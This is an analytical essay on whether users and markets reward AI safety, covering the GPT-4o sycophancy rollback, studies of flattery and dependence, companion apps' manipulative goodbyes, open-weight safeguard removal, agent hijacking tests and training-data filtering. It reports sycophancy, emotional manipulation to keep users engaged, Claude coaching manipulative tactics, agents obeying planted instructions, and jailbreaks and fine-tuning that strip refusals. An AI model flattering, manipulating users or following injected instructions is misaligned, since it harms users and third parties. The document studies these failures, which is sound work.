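According to OpenAI, a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally had good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the positive test results than to the expert testers' impressions and released the new version.

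By Friday 25 April 2025, ChatGPT users had an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's first explanation, reposted on its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

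The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, because OpenAI had no reason to invent an embarrassing account of its decision. It also shows that users will tolerate only so much flattery. Feedback from the full user base helped to reverse the update within days, probably because the flattery was so obvious. Milder sycophancy is less likely to provoke complaints.

### What flattering answers do to people

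Milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where members judge who is to blame in a dispute. Members had judged all of these users to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the user in 51% of cases on average.

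The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI over eight exchanges. Half got a model that endorsed their actions, and the rest got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read an endorsing answer, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

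Telling participants whether a human or an AI had written the answer did not change its effect on their judgement, so labelling answers "written by AI" is unlikely to protect people from flattery.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these results. They compared an AI that told people they were right with one that told them they were wrong. Many people might prefer the first just because they dislike being scolded, and the scolding may account for some of the difference in willingness to apologise.

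In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The neutral AI set out several perspectives without taking sides. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objective advice.

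So people still prefer sycophantic AI in a fairer comparison, but the evidence that it harms their judgement is weaker. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or see that person's side less, than one with the neutral AI did.

Many participants in the choice experiment had tried all three products and preferred the sycophantic one, whereas buyers in Akerlof's used-car market would have picked the better product if they could have identified it. But nobody told the participants that the product was sycophantic, and some might have chosen differently if they had known.

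Ratings from real use fit the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic staff, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any kind got more thumbs-up than average.

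Ratings were above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. They were lower where users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and later said "it wasn't me". Users seem to mark a response down for harm only if they notice the harm. People who rate responses may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

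### Effects over weeks of use

A single conversation can't reveal whether people come to depend on a chatbot, so OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

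In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

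The expressive voice raised average use from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 minutes. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice were less dependent and slightly less lonely than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. A feature that increases engagement therefore isn't always harmful.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to vary the chatbot's warmth more precisely. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Some versions joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the user, while others were cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

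At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. But people with warm versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Their emotional and social health was no better. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and for 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose. The researchers estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

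Short tests exaggerate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later, so even a purely commercial developer may choose a more restrained one if it tests for a month. But the developer may also find that warm versions make people want to come back, and retention figures don't distinguish wanting to use a chatbot from enjoying it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who discussed them with a neutral AI, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow, level off or disappear.

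### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers objected, and OpenAI brought it back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

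Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. The #keep4o movement called the decision to withdraw the model a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users built their own versions of it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

Small also notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits name GPT-4o, and that critics called it dangerously sycophantic. The people who loved the model may have been reacting to the same qualities as the families who sued. But OpenAI says users valued GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work. A model can be warm without telling people that they are always right, so the protests don't prove that users wanted flattery.

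The customers got much of what they asked for. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Although these subscribers were the people most attached to the old model, they had the same influence as Spence's undecided buyer because they might leave.

### What subscriptions and advertising reward

Advertising and subscriptions give developers different reasons to care about engagement. Suppose a reply costs one cent to produce and a subscription costs $20 a month. The developer makes $17 a month from a subscriber who sends 300 messages and $11 from one who sends 900, so heavier use reduces profit unless it also makes people stay longer. If the light user has a 10% chance of cancelling each month, and attachment to the chatbot cuts the heavy user's chance to 5%, the light user stays 10 months on average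 and the heavy user stays 20. The developer then makes $170 from the light user and $220 from the heavy one. A developer that sells subscriptions therefore gains more from users' attachment to the chatbot than from the time they spend on it.

Advertising can make each additional message profitable. If a free user sees advertisements worth 1.5 cents per reply, 600 extra messages a month bring in $3 after costs. Advertising revenue matters because few users subscribe. In early 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, according to 9to5Mac, so about 6% paid. By then, OpenAI had decided to introduce advertisements.

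Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, show how far companies can go to keep users engaged. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They counted the replies that used guilt, pressure or a teasing hint to keep the user there.

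| App | Manipulative replies | Advertisements | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The three apps with advertisements average 43%, compared with 29% for the two that sell extras without them. But Chai has advertisements and the lowest rate of the five, and five apps are too few to attribute the difference to advertising. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can simply say goodbye. It is unclear from the audit whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

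AI companions can keep users talking by replying manipulatively when they say goodbye. In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. After a polite farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing first, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained most of this effect and enjoyment explained none of it, while anger made people respond to more forceful replies. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

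This is the clearest case of engagement without approval or any evident benefit. The tactics can also drive customers away, since they made people in a later experiment more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. The effect was strongest for needy or coercive language, so a company has more reason to drop "Please don't leave, I need you!" than a hint about something left unsaid.

### When consumers reward safety

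Consumers do reward some safety properties. Parents may want controls over what a child can do with a chatbot, and developers want to keep the parents who pay for it as customers. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. The lawsuit may have mattered more than customer demand. OpenAI also doesn't charge extra for the controls, so their release isn't evidence of what parents would pay.

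Demand for privacy is also hard to judge. ChatGPT users can change a setting to keep their conversations out of training, whereas business customers commonly get this protection in their contracts. Many people probably want confidentiality in principle but think little about it while chatting. In the British trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and warmer versions of the chatbot raised it slightly. A warmer chatbot can therefore put more private information at risk even when users haven't asked for less protection.

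The most striking case of consumers reacting to a developer's ethics followed Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% that day and 51% on Saturday, according to Tech Digest. If each figure compares with the day before, downloads roughly doubled in two days. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude was the most downloaded US app on Saturday.

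At the same time, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On Monday 2 March, Claude had about 149,000 US downloads and ChatGPT 124,000, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff*.

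These downloads and uninstalls are evidence that consumers care about more than their own convenience. The dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so people were rewarding Anthropic for protecting others. But they gave up little, because downloading a free app takes a minute. Monday's lead of 25,000 downloads was also tiny compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The figures cover less than a week, and uninstalling an app does not cancel a subscription.

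Publicity may explain part of the rise, because heavy news coverage of a company will bring in some people who have no opinion about autonomous weapons. Claude had already entered the top ten of Apple's US App Store on 13 February, after Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign mocked the plan for advertisements in ChatGPT.

The episode suggests that consumers respond to safety when it becomes a simple public story about two named companies. Sycophancy rarely produces such a story, and consumers can't tell from a download page which assistant would have told the man to apologise to his sister.

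### What developers have changed

OpenAI's main reply to the criticism is that it misread user feedback and has corrected its process. After the April update, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and to hold back a model for bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The second promise matters more because it means giving up some user approval for safety. OpenAI still decides when to hold a model back, and must weigh vague concerns against a measured gain in users.

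Developers can also point out that they don't train only on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not change the rate of such responses much, so the model did not share the bias in users' ratings but did not correct it either.

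OpenAI and Anthropic have both helped produce evidence against their own products, though no customer asked for this research. OpenAI did so through the trial with MIT, and Anthropic through its study of Claude.

The other response is to give users more choice. OpenAI describes its approach as "treating adults like adults", and there is a good argument for it, since a grieving widower may know better than a product manager whether he wants a warm voice. However, the choice experiment suggests that many people will pick the sycophantic option, and the British trial suggests that a choice of tone that seems cosmetic can affect how attached users become to the assistant. Choice would serve users better if they could see its effects, for example in a monthly summary of how often the assistant had disagreed with them.

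### Harms that ratings don't record

Market signals reveal almost nothing about harms that develop slowly. If a friendship weakens over two years, the user is unlikely to trace this to a chatbot, let alone switch to another one. A developer could detect such harms by following users for years and comparing them with people who use a more restrained version. The study would be expensive, and it might show that the company should sell a less popular product.

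Dependence is an even harder problem because it can bring in money. A person who feels unable to decide anything without an assistant is likely to keep subscribing. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and worried about running out of messages. A competitor can't easily win these users with a safer product when their greatest fear is losing the one they have.

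The evidence is thinnest for minors. The long trials of dependence recruited adults, yet nearly a third of American teenagers say they have had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. When a teenager uses a free account, the developer doesn't risk losing a paying parent. OpenAI now estimates users' ages in most countries to identify those under 18, but a 16-year-old the system mistakes for an adult gets none of the added protection.

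People affected by what users do with an assistant have no influence over it as customers. Claude sometimes told users that a partner or relative was "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In other conversations, it spent 50 to 100 exchanges writing romantic messages, word for word, for users to send to people who had no chance to rate them. It also advised those users on how many hours to wait before replying and which manipulative tactics to use.

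## What users of open-weight models choose

When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone within days. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot do this, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model without contacting the developer again.

The developer therefore can't monitor how people use the model. If someone asks it about poisons every day, the developer won't notice and has no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, and the faulty copies keep working.

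People who hold the weights can also alter the model. Its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of extra training, or fewer, consistently defeat earlier protections. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, at a few thousand dollars of computing. One person can do this and share the altered model, so others don't have to pay to remove the safeguards.

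Many users benefit when the developer loses this control. A bank that has spent weeks validating a downloaded model can keep that exact version for as long as it likes. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who liked the model could have kept using it without petitioning the company.

### Cost, control and privacy

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to Amazon (2026), customers had told the company that open weights gave them control, whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Amazon also advertises Ergo's speed and price. On an internal set of coding tasks, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese rival.

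Ergo solved 65% of those tasks. Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights the French developer Mistral released in late October, solved 39%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which is not open, solved 85%. Amazon designed the test, so the ranking may favour Ergo. Even on Amazon's figures, a company that picks Ergo over Opus 5.5 gives up a good deal of capability for a lower price or more control.

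Open-weight models are not always cheaper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. Companies with enough work to keep their own processors busy probably save the most.

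Airbnb, one such company, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each day they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That is about 10 million requests a month. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, a closed model would cost Airbnb $100,000 a month. If eight rented processors at $3 an hour each could do the same work, they would cost about $17,500. Engineers' salaries would use up some of the savings, and a guesthouse that gets 50 questions a day would pay less for the closed model.

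Airbnb's models run on servers in the United States, so guests' messages don't have to go to Alibaba. This kind of privacy is a safety property, and some users of open-weight models pay for hardware and staff to get it. Independence from a vendor is another safety property they pay for in this way, and some governments fund national open models for the same reason.

### The House report on Chinese models

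The Airbnb figures come from an investigation by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who published their report on 20 November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined where the models came from, how companies acquired them, and whether American firms had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model matched that combination.

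DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything. Sales figures therefore miss much of the use of these models, and because the models are free, customers can't reward a safer one in the usual way, by paying more for it.

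DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, although it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Companies can also remain partly dependent on a vendor. They can keep the version they have, but the chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Some customers don't know they are using a Chinese model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Buyers who care about a model's origin or safety could then at least see what they were getting, which would ease the problem Akerlof described.

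The investigation focused on three companies that used Chinese models, so it can't show how common this is among American firms. The chairs also have policies to promote: a national programme to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work. But the companies' accounts of which models they use are credible, because none of them gains from exaggerating its use of Chinese technology to Congress.

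### Do these users pay for safety?

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says companies and utilities will ignore security and safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Government tests of Chinese models partly support him, and also suggest a distinction between safeguards that protect the user and those that protect everyone else.

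Hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions planted in an email or document, endangers the user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away their users' passwords. Misuse differs because the user wants the harmful result.

| Model | Tested | Misuse by the user | Hijacking by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick | 12 times as likely as leading US models |
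| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks in building working attacks | No publicly known attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive hacking | Not covered |

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models answered 8% of the malicious requests. Within a year, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had a model that resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it still gave fuller answers to sensitive biology questions than American models did. One would expect this if business users care about hijacking and few users care about misuse, though two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend.

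The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot then released the weights as planned.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the Chinese models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the bare weights on its own servers, while it tested the American models with the filters their developers add for the public. CAISI also works for a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download the bare weights, so how the model behaves without filters still matters.

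Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, despite their poor safeguards. Stronger safeguards don't seem to drive users away either. CAISI reports that in its first month, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. This implies that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, even though OpenAI had put much more effort into testing it for misuse.

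Figures for hosted use show the opposite pattern. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek V3.1 had 97.5 million queries in four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model had in its first month, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Price, ability and publicity could explain both results. Most users probably don't care about safeguards against misuse, so they won't pay for them.

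Some people dislike these safeguards enough to remove them or look for a copy without them. Their payment in the formula for safety demand would be negative. They include criminals, but also novelists who want to write about violence and security engineers testing their own networks. Download counts for altered copies are a poor guide to the size of this group, because one automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times and a single download may serve thousands of people.

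The results developers publish also suggest what they think users want. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, but reported no results for safeguards or resistance to hijacking. If safeguards attracted users, Z.ai would have had good reason to report the model's low hijacking rate.

### Why a developer might invest anyway

OpenAI had more to lose than most developers when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, because a disaster involving the free model could have damaged its much larger paid business. It therefore tested how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared this version with other models.

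The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for both dangers. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals because it assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards. But it can't make a model safer once someone has downloaded it, and it depends on OpenAI's staff being as skilled as future attackers, who will have better tools. Also, when developers judge a model against those already available, each release can look acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total danger grows a great deal.

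Z.ai also took some precautions with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part and that Z.ai then released the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Because the market moves fast, the delay is some evidence that Z.ai cares about safety or its reputation.

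In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's results for the previous version make the finding plausible.

Defenders have more time if closed developers reach a dangerous ability first and limit who can use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to such a model, and they found more than 10,000 software flaws before the open-weight GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. But the gap between closed and open-weight models is usually short. UK AISI found that the best open-weight model in June 2026 was four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a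 similar estimate for GLM-5.3.

Law and national policy can give developers a reason to invest in safety when users don't. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. In the United States, an article in Just Security proposes testing standards for both open and closed models, covering hijacking, hidden backdoors and other measurable faults. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, can issue such standards but cannot make them binding. Developers would still have a reason to meet them if federal agencies or large companies refused to buy products that failed the tests.

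### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A more durable safeguard is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) and filtering some of the training text.

Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept the documents with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the main training set. The stricter version removed all the others. The looser version, for the last phase of training, used a small language model to check the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

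The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless themselves but serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on them, and their other abilities did not suffer. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about these topics, more than ten times as much as models with conventional safeguards could withstand.

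Filtering also costs little. It used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and took 80 processors about a day and a half, or about $8,600 at $3 per processor-hour. A developer with 50 times as much text might pay around $430,000, a small sum for a company that trains a leading model. So a developer may filter for the sake of its reputation, even though the people who download the model gain nothing from it. A vaccine company might even be worse off, because the model would know less about viruses.

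Filtering leaves a large gap because a model can still use the missing documents if an attacker supplies them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined supplying documents with further training. Filtering also suits factual knowledge better than general skills. Hacking, for example, relies largely on programming ability, which many users want from the model.

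Later experiments tried to strengthen the method. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. The researchers removed the documents with the most medical content from the training text. Every 50 steps, they used some of the removed documents for a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered text.

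| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The advantage grows with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are hundreds of times larger than those tested. But 2 million tokens is only about 20 novels' worth of text, so an attacker could still manage it easily. The suppressed models also lost some knowledge of ordinary biology. After a longer attack, the largest one was no better protected on medical exam questions than a model whose developer had filtered individual words instead of whole documents.

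These token counts are far smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a small model could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered one, a task that includes learning its style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested when a larger model could answer specialised questions.

Filtering may work less well for models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover harmful abilities from Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded some viruses from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments training Evo 2 on the excluded viruses show that some abilities improve, but not how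 good the model would have been without filtering.

The same paper describes an alternative in which the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then deletes that part before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for closed models, in which a developer trains a filtered model and then teaches the missing material to a second copy. Unlike ordinary filtering, either approach would give the vaccine company a reason to pay.

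### What researchers gain from open weights

Much of this research requires access to model weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so others can study how removing the text changed the models. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots also depended on an open model. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's help, and anyone can repeat the tests to check the results.

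Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's hacking ability can help people defend systems. A hospital with a small budget can search its own software for flaws without applying to a closed developer's access programme. Such benefits are externalities too, because neither the hospital nor the researchers pay the developer, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights has little financial reason to consider them.

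### Filters added downstream

Demand for safeguards may reappear among the companies that provide open-weight models to users. Most people use these models through a product such as Airbnb's assistant or through a hosting company, without downloading them. Airbnb has its own reasons to keep its assistant from insulting guests, however Alibaba trained the underlying model. Hosting companies can block dangerous requests and suspend accounts, and Amazon sells adjustable filters to customers of Bedrock, its hosting service for Ergo and many other models.

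These additions can make a large difference. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, warns that some of its results on refusals and knowledge reflect the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A weak score for bare weights may therefore be a poor guide to the product a company would end up with. A developer can also reasonably leave some filtering to others, since a children's tutor and a security company need different filters.

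Downstream filters mainly protect the customers a deployer wants to keep. They don't help when the person running the model wants to do harm. The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A host that noticed the attack could have cut off access, but an attacker with their own processors doesn't need a host and won't pay for a filter.

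Large banks can spend more on their own defences, but a town library or a family business often can't. The classmate in a fake nude picture can't protect herself by choosing a carefully filtered product, because the boy who made the picture chose the model.

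## Neutrality and accountability in civilian government purchases

People who contact a benefits office can't choose which chatbot answers them or switch to a rival if its answers are poor, so the agency that buys the chatbot has to demand safety on their behalf. Civilian agencies want much of what businesses want, such as security and control over their data. Since July 2025, the US government has also required ideological neutrality, which businesses did not name as a worry in surveys.

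### What American agencies must ask for

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers the security of cloud services. Agencies can reuse a single security review of a product, but an official at each agency must still authorise the product's use. Like a SOC 2 report, a FedRAMP authorisation is evidence about data protection, not about a model's answers.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, such as whether a person keeps a benefit. An agency must test such a system in advance, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and train and supervise the staff who use it. Someone at the agency who did not develop the system reviews the impact assessment. The agency must also offer affected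 people a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small pilot programmes are exempt.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the matching purchasing rules on the same day in memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memo requires contracts to let agencies keep testing a system after they buy it. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data that closely resemble real cases and that the vendor can't see, so that the vendor can't train its model on the test. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore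 the previous version of a system when a new one performs worse.

| Rules | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Secure cloud services | In law since 2022, with a faster process introduced from 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | In force; agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply |
| M-25-22 | Testing, data protection, freedom to change vendor | In force for new contracts since autumn 2025 |
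| Neutrality order and M-26-04 | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | In force; M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |
| General Services Administration clause | Data protection and reasonable efforts at accuracy | In effect since 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |

### The neutrality order

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that developers not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases it was meant to exclude, according to Crowell & Moring's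 *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

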